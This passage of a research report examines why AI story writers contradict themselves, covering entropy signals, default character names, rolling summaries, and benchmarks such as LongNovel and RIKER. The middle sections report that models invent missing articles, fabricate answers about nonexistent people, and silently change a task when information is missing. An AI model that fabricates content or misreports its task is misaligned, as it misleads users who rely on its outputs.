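Li and colleagues also looked for warning signs in the probabilities of the next token. They used Shannon entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the candidates. If the candidates have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

In the earlier example with "The evening round fell to", Idris had a probability of 64%, Anna 20%, Josefa 14% and Marta 2%, which gives an entropy of 1.39 bits. If Idris had 97% and the other three 1% each, the entropy would be 0.24 bits.

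Li and colleagues measured entropy in two fairly small models from the Qwen3 family. In the 30-billion-parameter model, entropy averaged 1.14 bits over the whole text and 1.28 bits in passages with errors, an increase of 12%. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it rose from 1.07 to 1.28 bits, or 19%. They conclude that the model "does not err unknowingly" and suggest running a consistency check whenever entropy passes a threshold.

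The measurements support a weaker conclusion. Entropy can be high because the model is unsure of a fact, or because many continuations would be equally good, as when it names a new character. Sentences that mention names, dates and amounts may have high entropy even when they are correct. A fair test would compare wrong statements with correct statements of the same kind, but this one compares them with the whole text, including routine phrases.

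Individual errors are also hard to judge from an average. In the passages with errors, both models still gave the tokens they wrote an average probability of about 65%, compared with about 70% in the whole text. The models could have been confident in many of their mistakes. Li and colleagues do not report how many errors a threshold would catch or how many correct passages it would flag, so the value of the proposed warning is unknown.

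### Where in the story the errors appear

For each contradiction, the checker records where the story establishes the fact and where it contradicts it. Li and colleagues report average positions for seven subtypes, as percentages of the story's length:

| Subtype | Fact | Contradiction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute time | 22.6% | 48.9% | 29.7% |
| Core rules of the world | 23.7% | 39.4% | 23.4% |
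| Quantities | 23.4% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Geography | 20.4% | 39.2% | 31.0% |
| Names | 21.6% | 34.4% | 23.3% |
| Memory | 21.8% | 38.2% | 25.4% |
| Perspective | 13.7% | 12.2% | 4.7% |

In a 9,000-word story, the average distance between a contradiction and the earlier passage it conflicts with is about 2,100 words for names and 2,800 for geography. A model that writes such a story in a single output still has the earlier passage in its context window when it writes the contradiction, so missing text cannot explain these errors.

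Li and colleagues write that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a story, but the average position of errors falls in that range only for absolute time and quantities. Errors in names average 34%. Averages also can't show that errors cluster, because one error at 10% and another at 90% average 50%.

In some pairs about names and geography, the checker must also have labelled the earlier passage as the contradiction, which is wrong under the rule that the earlier statement stands. If every contradiction came after the fact it contradicts, the average distance between the two for names would equal the difference between their average positions, which is 12.8 percentage points. The published distance is 23.3. The average distance for geography is also larger than the difference between the average positions.

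The averages show that most of the detected errors involve passages in the first half. If the pairs were spread evenly over the stories, their midpoints would average 50% of the way through, but they average 28% for names and 30% for geography. Either the models contradict themselves more in the early part of a story, or the checker reads that part more thoroughly. The test with planted errors can't show which explanation is right, because Li and colleagues did not report recall by position.

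They also tested whether different kinds of error occur in the same stories. Factual errors had a correlation of 0.30 with characterisation errors and 0.26 with world-building errors, while style errors had almost no correlation with any other category. Shared causes could explain the correlations, but so could differences in length, since a longer story has more opportunities for every kind of error.

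### Finding errors in longer texts

*LongNovel* (2026) tests how well models detect errors when the source is much longer. The model receives part of a novel and a summary of it, and judges whether the summary is faithful. This is indirect evidence about generated stories, but checking a new chapter against the earlier ones is a similar task.

The source texts come from 29 Chinese novels and a collection of English books, and are about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens long. Half of the 600 test summaries contain errors. Older models made some of these errors naturally, and a model inserted the others into summaries written by people. The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of faulty summaries and the percentage of faithful summaries that the model judges correctly. Guessing gives 50%.

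| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained for the task | 77.5% | 79.5% | 75.0% | 72.0% |

*LongNovel* describes a downward trend with length, which fits several of the older models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest model tested, shows no decline, but the two longest settings have only 100 summaries each, and the model's 95% confidence interval at 100,000 tokens runs from 75% to 90%.

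Overall accuracy can hide a strong bias toward accepting or rejecting summaries. At 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 98% of the faithful summaries but caught only 36% of the faulty ones. As a checker, it would make most novels look consistent. When the researchers split the summaries into short segments and rejected any summary with a failed segment, the same model caught 92% of the faulty summaries but accepted only 8% of the faithful ones, because one false alarm was enough to reject a summary.

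At the longest setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 67% to 48% when the summary came before the novel instead of after it.

One of the benchmark's eight error types, "entity hallucination", covers wrong characters, places and pronouns, and reversals of who did what to whom. In one planted example, a summary of *Sense and Sensibility* has Elinor fall in love with Robert Ferrars instead of his brother Edward. Another faulty summary says that a man named Su Qin knelt at his master's grave for three thousand years. In the novel, a first-person narrator does this, and Su Qin appears only in a later chapter. To catch the error, a model has to work out who "I" is across several chapters.

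GPT-5.2-chat identified 83% of the numerical errors but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. An error counted as identified only if the model's explanation named it, so the model got no credit for rejecting a summary for the wrong reason.

Even a numerical error can go unnoticed if the number is correct elsewhere in the book. In one novel, an emperor sends 70,000 soldiers abroad and leads 40,000 against a rebellious prince at home. In the summary, he puts down the rebellion with 70,000, and a DeepSeek-V4 model gave the summary full marks.

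## Where invented names come from

By chapter three of the clinic story, the nurse already has a name, but a new patient could be called almost anything. In such cases, models tend to choose from a small set of default names. These defaults are a possible source of invented characters, because a model that no longer has the nurse's name in its input may write a different one. Two large studies from 2026 measured default names, but only in new short stories, not in the later chapters of long ones.

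### The same few names

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story without specifying a subject. They used five wordings, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", and sent each model every wording 1,000 times. The 20,000 stories averaged 640 words.

At least one of 11 words appears in 88.3% of the stories. Three are names. "Elias" appears in 26.5% of the stories, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. The rest are seven occupations, such as clockmaker and librarian, and one setting, the lighthouse.

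The combined figures don't show how widely the models differ in the names they use most. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote "Elias" 10,752 times per million words, GPT-5.4-Mini wrote "Mara" 10,718 times, and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote "Elara" 6,626 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 used each of the three fewer than 50 times per million words.

Claude has other default names for other kinds of request. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked each model 30 times for a fictional expert. "Elena Vasquez" appeared in 23% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers and 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's. In *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude 100 times to name a spaceship pilot in a novel, and 31 of the answers were "Kira Voss" and 19 were "Kira Vance". A model may therefore have quite different default names for a nurse and a lighthouse keeper.

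Default names also change between model versions. "Elena Vasquez" fell from 66% in Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, to 6% in Sonnet 4.6. Brzozowski and Chung call this active suppression, but the decline could also be a side effect of other changes in training.

They also argue that default names come in linked pairs. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for two characters, "Marcus Chen" appeared in three of 30 answers, and all three also included "Elena Vasquez". The evidence is weaker for Sonnet 4, which used the names most. "Elena Vasquez" appeared in 60% of its answers and "Marcus Chen" in 30%, so they would appear together in 18% by chance. They appeared together in 23%, a difference of one or two answers.

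### What the training data shows

Developers call a model's initial training on existing text pretraining. In a second stage, post-training, the model learns from a much smaller set of example answers, comparisons between answers and scored attempts. The Allen Institute publishes the data for both stages of OLMo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the names there. They also counted them in 2,700 contemporary English novels. The figures are occurrences per million words:

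| Name | Published novels | Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | Stories in its post-training data | Stories written by OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |

Published novels and pretraining cannot explain these preferences. The names are more common in the post-training stories, though still far rarer than in OLMo's own. Ranked by frequency, the three names are in the same order in the post-training stories as in OLMo's output, and in the opposite order in the pretraining fiction. Three names are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits a preference that starts in post-training data and grows stronger during training.

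Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, 3,053 (just under 4%) contain at least one of the 11 words, though some of these may mention only a baker or a mayor. The share was 3.0% in the example answers, 8.0% in the preferred answers from comparisons and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores.

This shows where OLMo 3 could have picked up the words, but not that these stories caused the preference. Testing that would require removing the stories and retraining the model. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other post-training stories, and so toward the harmless stories that remain. Alternatively, a bare request for a story may resemble the requests that produced those few generic stories. The tracing covers only OLMo because the other three models'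 training data is not public.

### The Slop Ratio

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested ways to make names more varied. They generated 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German with 20 models, counting variants such as the same model with and without reasoning separately. Each story had to include five given objects or images in order. Stories generated without a special naming method used about 800 tokens on average, including the instructions, so their average length was at most about 600 words.

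Their main measure is the Slop Ratio, after the slang term "slop" for generic AI output. It is the probability that two characters drawn at random from a collection of stories share a name. If the collection has N named characters and cᵢ of them have name i, then:

Slop Ratio = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose three of a collection's ten characters are called Elias, two are called Mara and the other five have unique names. The unique names add nothing to the numerator, which is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. The denominator is 10 × 9 = 90, so the Slop Ratio is 8/90, or about 8.9%.

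The average Slop Ratio for ordinary generation was 7.3%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 18.8%, with 75 characters called Elias in about 200 stories. A high ratio makes the stories monotonous for anyone who reads many of them, but it does not make any single story inconsistent.

### Speculative naming

The method that worked best, speculative naming, postpones the choice of names until the story is finished:

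1. The model writes the story with a numbered placeholder for each character.
2. In a second call, it proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each set.
3. A program scores every proposed name by how common it is, using either its share of characters in the model's ordinary stories or its share in the current run, whichever is larger. The count for the current run takes effect once it includes more than 50 characters.
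4. The program discards any set with a name that scores 2% or more, and takes the remaining set with the highest stated probability. If no set remains, it takes the one with the lowest total score.
5. It puts the names into the story and updates the count.

A less strict version replaces the cut-off in step 4 with a random draw. Each set has a weight of p × exp(−λs), where p is its stated probability, s is the total score of its names and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one set has a stated probability of 60% and a score of 0.20, and another has 40% and 0.01, their weights at λ = 10 are 0.081 and 0.362, so the program picks the first set 18% of the time.

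The strict version lowered the average Slop Ratio from 7.3% to 0.4%. Most of the improvement came from the first two steps, placeholders and five proposals, which lowered the ratio to 0.8% without a penalty for common names. The strict version used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

Three readers, one of them an author of the study, compared stories without knowing which method had produced them. They found the names from the strict version more natural in six comparisons and the ordinary names in two, with four ties. These are too few comparisons to show a real preference.

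### Banned names and their replacements

A simpler approach is to give the model a list of its 20 most common names and forbid them. This reduced the part of the Slop Ratio from familiar default names from 7.0% to 0.2%, but the part from other names rose from 0.2% to 1.4%, a shift that Mozo Quesada and colleagues call the balloon effect. The total still fell by more than three-quarters.

In some models, the new favourites were about as common as the old ones. Gemma 3 called 68 characters Tiber without the ban and 44 Hemlock with it. Ministral 3 went from 30 characters called Elias to 42 called Veyra. Llama 3.3 rarely named its characters without the ban, but with it called 78 Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine. The names also became stranger: in English, the share that appear in a register of real American first names fell from 52% to 20%, while the share for strict speculative naming was 44%. A general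 instruction to avoid clichéd names did not reduce repetition.

Banning certain names does not stop a model from inventing characters either. If chapter three credits the evening round to an invented nurse, the contradiction is the same whether the nurse is called Elara or Hemlock, but an editor who looks out for typical AI names may be less likely to notice Hemlock.

### Two characters with the same name

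Strict speculative naming also reduced repeated names within individual stories. Two characters shared a first name in 4.3% of ordinary stories with at least two named characters, compared with 0.2% under strict speculative naming. The program scores each name separately and does not check a set for repeated first names, so the decline is a by-product of greater variety.

A shared name is a problem only when readers can't tell which character it refers to, as with the surgeon and the baker who are both called Anna.

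Two characters from different stories shared a name more often (7.3%) than two characters within a story did (4.3%), even though the first figure counts only matching full names and the second also counts characters with different surnames. This suggests that models are less likely to choose a name the story has already used for someone else. However, the stories are very short, and the study does not show how often names repeat in a novel, which has many more characters, introduced much further apart.

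### Do default names replace lost ones?

Both large studies measured which names models choose freely in stories a few hundred words long, so they don't show that a model that loses a character's name in a longer story will write Elias or Elara instead. By chapter ten, the model's input usually contains other names, a setting and a good deal about the character, all of which could make a different name more likely.

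The closest evidence comes from name cloze, a reading task in which a model has to restore a name removed from a passage. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2023) used 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. The passages were 40 to 60 tokens long and contained no other names, so a correct answer normally required knowledge of the book.

One comparison used two equally long lists of names, one from the books where GPT-4 was most accurate and one from those where it was least accurate. GPT-4's wrong answers about other books came from the first list nearly four times as often as from the second. This supports the idea that a model fills a gap with names that were prominent in its training.

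Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, ran a similar test on 20 well-known novels with GPT-4o and other models from the same period. For the English passages, 78% of the wrong answers were other names, and less than 1% were refusals to guess. But the models were instructed to guess, so this does not show that a model would supply a wrong name when it could use a description such as "the nurse" instead.

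The most common wrong names in English were John, Tom, Elizabeth and Harry, which suit the books in the test far better than Elara would. Elizabeth and Harry are the main characters of two of the books. Some wrong answers were names of other characters in the same book, such as "Charles" for Mr. Lorry in *A Tale of Two Cities*. The models tested are older than those in the studies of default names and may have had different defaults, but the results suggest that the surrounding text strongly affects which wrong name a model gives.

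In the few published examples from generated stories, the replacements also suit their surroundings. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a patient is named Michael Johnson in a hospital file but Robert Wilson on his identity card. In Wan and Chen's story, Bishop Armitage becomes Bishop Haldane. Neither replacement is among the default names described above, but two cases are weak evidence of how often default names appear.

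A replacement name could also come from the story itself. AI Dungeon's *Why does the AI forget or mix things up?*, a help page for a text-adventure service, says that a model that has seen the name Bob is more likely to use it for other characters, but gives no measurements. If this is the usual cause, known characters would appear in the wrong role, such as Josefa doing the evening round.

### An experiment that would settle it

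No published study appears to have tested directly whether default names replace lost ones. An experiment could start with a set of long stories, each with a character like Idris who has a clear role and a name the model rarely chooses by default. A distinctive name matters because a default name could otherwise match the correct one by luck. For each story, the model would write the next scene under three conditions:

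- The input contains all the earlier chapters, including the character's name.
- The input is the same except that "the nurse" replaces the name throughout.
- The input contains all the earlier chapters, and the request asks for a scene that introduces a new nurse.

In the first two conditions, the request would ask for a scene with the nurse without giving a name or asking for one. The researchers would record whether the model wrote the original name, another character's name, a default name, some other new name or no name. They would need to find the default names beforehand by asking the same model for many new stories with a nurse, since the defaults depend on the role.

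*CineSubBench* (2026), which has models write narratives from film subtitles, found that replacing the central characters' names lowered the average score of all five models it tested. The drop was statistically clear for two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A test of this effect should keep all the other names the same across conditions.

If default names replace lost ones, they should be much more common in the second condition than in the first, and about as common as in the third. If the model mostly uses names from elsewhere in the story, AI Dungeon's explanation would be better. If it mostly writes "the nurse", a missing name alone rarely produces an invented character. About 75 stories per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in default names from 5% to 20%. A follow-up could use a rolling summary that leaves out the name, which is closer to how a chapter-by-chapter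 system would lose it.

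## What a model writes when earlier chapters are missing

Story-writing systems often leave earlier text out of a model's input, usually to save space. They can do this in several ways, each of which could cause a different mistake in the clinic story.

### How earlier text disappears

If a chat service drops chapter one to make room and keeps chapter two, the model can still read about Anna, Bram, the sale and the desk. It can no longer see Idris, who does not appear in chapter two, or the remark that he and Anna run the clinic alone. When someone has to do the evening round in chapter three, the model may invent a character such as Marta.

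A chapter-by-chapter system may send the model the outline but none of the earlier chapters. Suppose the outline's entry for chapter three has Josefa learn that the boat is gone while Anna, Idris and Bram are at her bedside. The entry doesn't identify who sold it, so the model could misattribute the confession to Idris when another character sold the boat in an earlier chapter.

A rolling summary might reduce chapter one to "Anna and a nurse treat Josefa's hand". This records that the clinic has a nurse but omits his name, Idris. If the model then calls the nurse "Marta", readers could take her for a new character or for Idris under the wrong name.

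Retrieval can return too little of the story. In Wan and Chen's system, each search result is a sentence plus the ones immediately before and after it. A search for the sale papers could find the sentence in which Bram locks them in the desk but miss the one a page earlier that puts him in the boatyard office. The model might then place the desk in the ward, which would be a wrong scene reference.

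A summary can also replace a fact with a false one. Wan and Chen traced an example in a 20,000-word fantasy that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote from a rolling summary. The hero carries a stone that sings when he meets one of his destined allies, and it sings twice in the early chapters. In a later version of the summary, the stone hums and pulses and "has never sung for him". The next chapter describes the stone as singing for the first time since a much earlier event. The summary was 2,644 words long by then, so Wan and Chen blame repeated paraphrasing, not a lack of space.

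In a 100,000-word story by GPT-5.6 Luna, birth dates determine who can safely approach a dangerous videotape. Daniel's birthday is 14 March in an early chapter, but 17 October in the summary and in a late chapter. Dr. Vale was born in 1961 in chapter 13, "approximately 1963" in the summary, and on 6 February 1963 in chapter 38. A model that reads a wrong date in the summary has no reason to look up the original, as it might if the date were missing.

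### Why missing text might cause invention

The argument that missing text causes invented characters has four steps:

1. The name is no longer in the model's input. The model cannot know it from training either, because the story is new.
2. The next scene needs someone in that role.
3. Training has made the model more likely to continue than to stop.
4. The model therefore supplies a name, which is probably wrong.

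Most of the relevant research concerns the third step. The novels in a model's pretraining data almost never break off because the author has lost the first chapter. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests also reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so guessing is always the better policy. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to score uncertain answers differently.

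Human preferences may add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate model outputs for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

These arguments are about questions with a right answer, but training on stories can create a similar incentive. When Wan and Chen trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write chapters, an attempt scored zero unless the model finished the chapter and updated its notes, so stopping to ask for a missing name would have scored zero. The score for a finished chapter also depended on its consistency with earlier ones, which should discourage wrong names. After 48 training steps, the density of reported contradictions in 20 test stories had fallen by 22%. Training that favours finishing a chapter can therefore still reduce errors if it also rewards consistency with the earlier text.

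### Objections to the argument

A scene may need a nurse without needing the nurse's name. "The nurse had finished the evening round" reads naturally and doesn't contradict the missing chapters. The model could also leave the nurse out or ask the user for the name, although in an automated system there may be nobody to answer.

A model with a search tool could look the name up. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely their multiple-choice answers are to be right, so a model may be able to detect when it is guessing. But it would also have to run the search. In Wan and Chen's forty-chapter, 100,000-word stories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched the earlier text about 17 times per story and GPT-5.6 Luna less than twice, although Luna reread whole chapters more often, about 28 times per story.

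A more serious objection is that models make the same errors when no text is missing. Wan and Chen had DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Luna write 10,000-word stories both in a single output, with everything written so far in the context window, and chapter by chapter from a rolling summary. Instance CED, which counts every contradiction the judge reports per 10,000 words, was 9.3 for DeepSeek's single outputs and 9.2 with the summary. For Luna, it was 8.0 and 6.7, respectively. Errors in names were also about as common either way, at 0.47 for single outputs and 0.39 with the summary for DeepSeek, and 0.40 and 0.42 for Luna.

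The comparison is not entirely fair, because the chapter-by-chapter stories, unlike the single outputs, had an outline, which may have made up for some of the missing text. Still, missing text cannot be the only cause of these errors.

### Requests with a missing article

In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) tested what models do when a request refers to something that isn't there. In one task, the model had to explain how the first of three news articles contradicted the second and agreed with the third, but they had removed one of the articles. The right response was to say that an article was missing, and either ask for it or decline to answer.

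GPT-4o did this only 12% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15%. When the task was to summarise and compare the three articles, the figures were 6% and 9%. The most common failure was to invent the missing article, which accounted for 81% to 95% of cases in a breakdown of GPT-4o's results by topic. Sometimes the model presented the invented article as real, and sometimes it said the article was hypothetical and carried on anyway.

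Models also worked around missing information by changing the task. In another test, they had to judge how well a response answered a question, using an article as evidence. When the question was missing, GPT-4o instead judged how well the response summarised the article. Similarly, a novelist who has forgotten the nurse's name could move the scene out of the clinic.

The exact rates are doubtful because the study's tables are inconsistent. In the test with the missing question, article or response, GPT-4o's success rate is 9% in the main results but averages 25% in the detailed ones. The study also tested models from 2024, none of which was a reasoning model.

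The gap in these requests was easy to see, since each mentioned three articles but supplied only two. A model that receives only chapter two has no such clue that chapter one named the nurse. If models overlook an obvious gap, they will probably overlook a hidden one too. But someone who asks for an analysis of three articles does not want a made-up one, whereas inventing people is a normal part of writing a story. The study supports the claim that models tend to carry on when something is missing, but it can't show how often they would replace a character's name.

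### Questions about people who do not exist

A much larger set of tests included questions about people and companies that never appear in the documents given to the models. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes the method, called RIKER. A program uses templates to turn a database of fictional people, companies and properties into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, with the same people appearing across related documents. Because the facts are already in the database, the program can generate questions with their correct answers, and no language model has to judge the results.

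Some of the questions are traps. Some of these ask about a person or company that appears in none of the documents, using a plausible name from an unused part of the same list. The only correct answer is "Unknown". Others ask for a detail that a document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The fabrication rate is the percentage of trap questions for which a model makes up an answer.

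Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, applied the method to 35 models with downloadable weights. The tests used 172 billion tokens in total, with four temperatures and eight runs for each combination of settings. All 35 models took the test with about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 took it with 128,000 tokens, and 11 with 200,000. The table gives the lowest fabrication rate that each model achieved at any temperature:

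| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |

At 32,000 tokens, the median model made up an answer to about a quarter of the trap questions. GLM 4.6 had one of the lowest rates at that length but the highest at 200,000 tokens. Roig had found a similar sharp rise in earlier tests, with rates of 10%, 23% and 79%.

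Most models made up answers more often as the text got longer, but few worsened as much as GLM 4.6. For the 11 models tested at all three lengths, the average rate of made-up answers was 24% at 32,000 tokens, 27% at 128,000 and 39% at 200,000. Two GLM models account for two-thirds of the increase between 128,000 and 200,000. No model tested at 200,000 tokens had a rate below 10%, but the five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 were not tested at that length. Some weak models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, made up fewer answers at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, but their overall accuracy fell.

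Skill at finding facts did not always prevent fabrication. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions about single documents correctly at 32,000 tokens, but made up answers to 53% of the trap questions. A model might likewise describe Idris correctly whenever he is in the text and still invent a nurse when he isn't. A low temperature did not reliably prevent fabrication either. In 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, the lowest fabrication rate came at a temperature above zero.

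In Roig's tests, all the documents were in the context window, and the trap questions asked about people who had never been in them. Many models readily gave details about these people, and a longer text often made this worse. The tests don't show what a model does when a name was in its input earlier and has since disappeared. The models were also answering factual questions, where making something up is always wrong. Still, the results suggest that sending the whole manuscript with every request may create its own problems, at least for some of the 2025 models Roig tested.

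### Story notes and rereading

Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, sends much less text and lets the model look up the rest. For each chapter, the model receives the user's request, the outline and the structured notes on characters, past events and unfulfilled promises. Before writing, it can reread up to three earlier chapters and run up to five searches. Afterwards it can correct up to three passages and must update the notes.

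To find out which parts help, Wan and Chen removed them one at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote stories of about 20,000 words from the same 100 prompts with each version, and a judge looked for contradictions in roughly the last 10,000 words. The version without rereading also lost the search and correction tools. The last row is a system that gives the model the outline and a rolling summary:

| Version | Instance CED | Errors in names | Errors in geography | Rereads and searches per story |
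|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full NSTAgent | 8.350 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 31.4 |
| Without notes | 9.400 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 52.9 |
| Without rereading | 9.786 | 0.48 | 0.64 | none |
| Rolling summary | 10.917 | 0.48 | 0.61 | none |

The full system's stories had 24% fewer reported contradictions than those written with the rolling summary. Removing either the notes or the rereading made the stories less consistent. Without notes, the model reread and searched far more often but still made more errors, so looking things up did not fully replace a record of what had happened.

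The columns for names and geography are the most relevant here. Errors in names were about twice as common without either the notes or the rereading. Errors in geography hardly changed without the notes but rose by half without the rereading. This makes sense if the notes record who the characters are but leave out much of the detail about places. However, the counts are small. The full system and the rolling summary differ by roughly 25 or 30 reports of name errors across 100 stories, and Wan and Chen did not test individual types of error for statistical significance.

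### Why the error densities are so high

These densities are far higher than those in Li and colleagues' benchmark, where most models scored below 2. DOME, a writing system that stores story facts in a graph, scored 1.03 in Li and colleagues' study and 16.8 in Wan and Chen's. The two studies used different writing models, but differences in measurement probably explain much of the gap.

One difference is how they count errors. The original benchmark's code counts at most one error per subtype in each story. Counted that way, DOME scores 9.6 in Wan and Chen's study, which reduces the gap from a factor of 16 to 9.

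Wan and Chen's judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also works differently from Li and colleagues' checker. It reports contradictions directly, without a separate stage for discarding consistent pairs. When Wan and Chen planted 120 contradictions in finished stories, their judge reported all of them, even with about 100,000 words between the conflicting statements. Li and colleagues' checker had a recall of only 55%, though Wan and Chen deliberately made their planted statements conspicuous.

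But the newer judge also raises false alarms. When Wan and Chen inserted 24 pairs of statements that did not conflict, the judge reported 19 of them as some kind of error. It also filed each planted contradiction under about four subtypes on average, which inflates the score under either counting method.

Finally, the judge finds more errors when it checks only part of a story. An early version of NSTAgent scored 1.5 at 20,000 words, counting each subtype once, when the judge checked the whole story. The finished version scores 5.4 when the judge checks only the last part. The finished system is unlikely to write that much worse.

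Comparisons between the versions of NSTAgent are more reliable than comparisons between the two studies, because all the versions used the same prompts, outlines, writing model and judge.

### Errors in names as the story grows

As a story gets longer, the rolling summary has to stand in for more and more text. If missing text causes errors in names, they should become more common. Wan and Chen's detailed results make it possible to check this. The table shows reported errors in names per 10,000 words, measured over roughly the last 10,000 words at each length:

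| Model and system | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rolling summary | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, rolling summary | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

With a rolling summary, both models made nearly twice as many errors in names at 100,000 words as at 10,000. Length alone could explain the rise, since a longer story has more names to confuse, but DeepSeek's errors did not increase with NSTAgent, even though its stories also grew longer. For DeepSeek, these results are the closest thing to direct evidence that losing the exact text causes errors in names. However, they include no separate count of invented characters. At 100,000 words, there were about 38 reports of errors in names with the rolling summary and 10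 with NSTAgent, from 50 stories with each system.

Luna's results are less clear. NSTAgent reduced its errors in names at 20,000 and 50,000 words but not at 100,000, and increased them at 10,000. The story in which Bishop Armitage becomes Bishop Haldane is one of the 10,000-word stories, although Luna could have reread the opening chapter to check his name.

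## How models link names to facts, and how the links fail

Models also get people and facts wrong when the relevant text is still in the context window. To write about the clinic's nurse in chapter three, a model has to connect "the nurse" with Idris and keep the facts about Idris separate from those about Anna and Bram. Researchers call this internal linking "entity binding". If it fails, the model can attribute Bram's confession to Idris even with chapters one and two in its input.

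Most research on binding uses questions about short, artificial texts, so it is indirect evidence about stories.

### How information moves between words

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer adds its output to those numbers, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the numbers at the final token determine the scores for each possible next token.

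Attention is the part of a layer that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, never the reverse. At the word "she", for example, it can bring in information from an earlier "Anna".

Researchers use activation patching to find out what the numbers computed inside a model do. They run the model on two prompts, copy some of the numbers from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes.

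### Three ways to find the right name

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used patching to study how models answer questions about texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". They found three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism uses order. If the question is "Who loves pie?", pie is in the second clause, so the model retrieves the person in the second clause.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. For "What does Ann love?", the model looks for the item linked to "Ann". This works because "Ann" comes before "pie", so attention can copy her name to the token "pie".
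- The reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer. "Who loves pie?" needs one because attention cannot copy "pie" back to "Ann". Instead, the token "pie" picks up a pointer to "Ann", which the model retrieves when "pie" appears in the question.

Normally all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers built pairs of prompts like this one:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
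|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. If the model then answers "jam", it used position, because the second question is about clause 2. "Ale" indicates the lexical mechanism, because Ann loves ale in the first prompt. "Pie" indicates the reflexive mechanism, which still points to the second prompt's answer. "Tea" means the copying had no effect.

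The study covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It used ten tasks, such as tracking who put which object in which room, but ran only two of the models on all ten. The prompts contained up to 20 groups of linked items. Position was the main mechanism for the first and last groups. In the middle of 20 groups, it explained only about 20% of the smallest Gemma model's answers, and the other two mechanisms became more important. Answers that none of the three mechanisms explained usually came from a group close to the one that position indicated.

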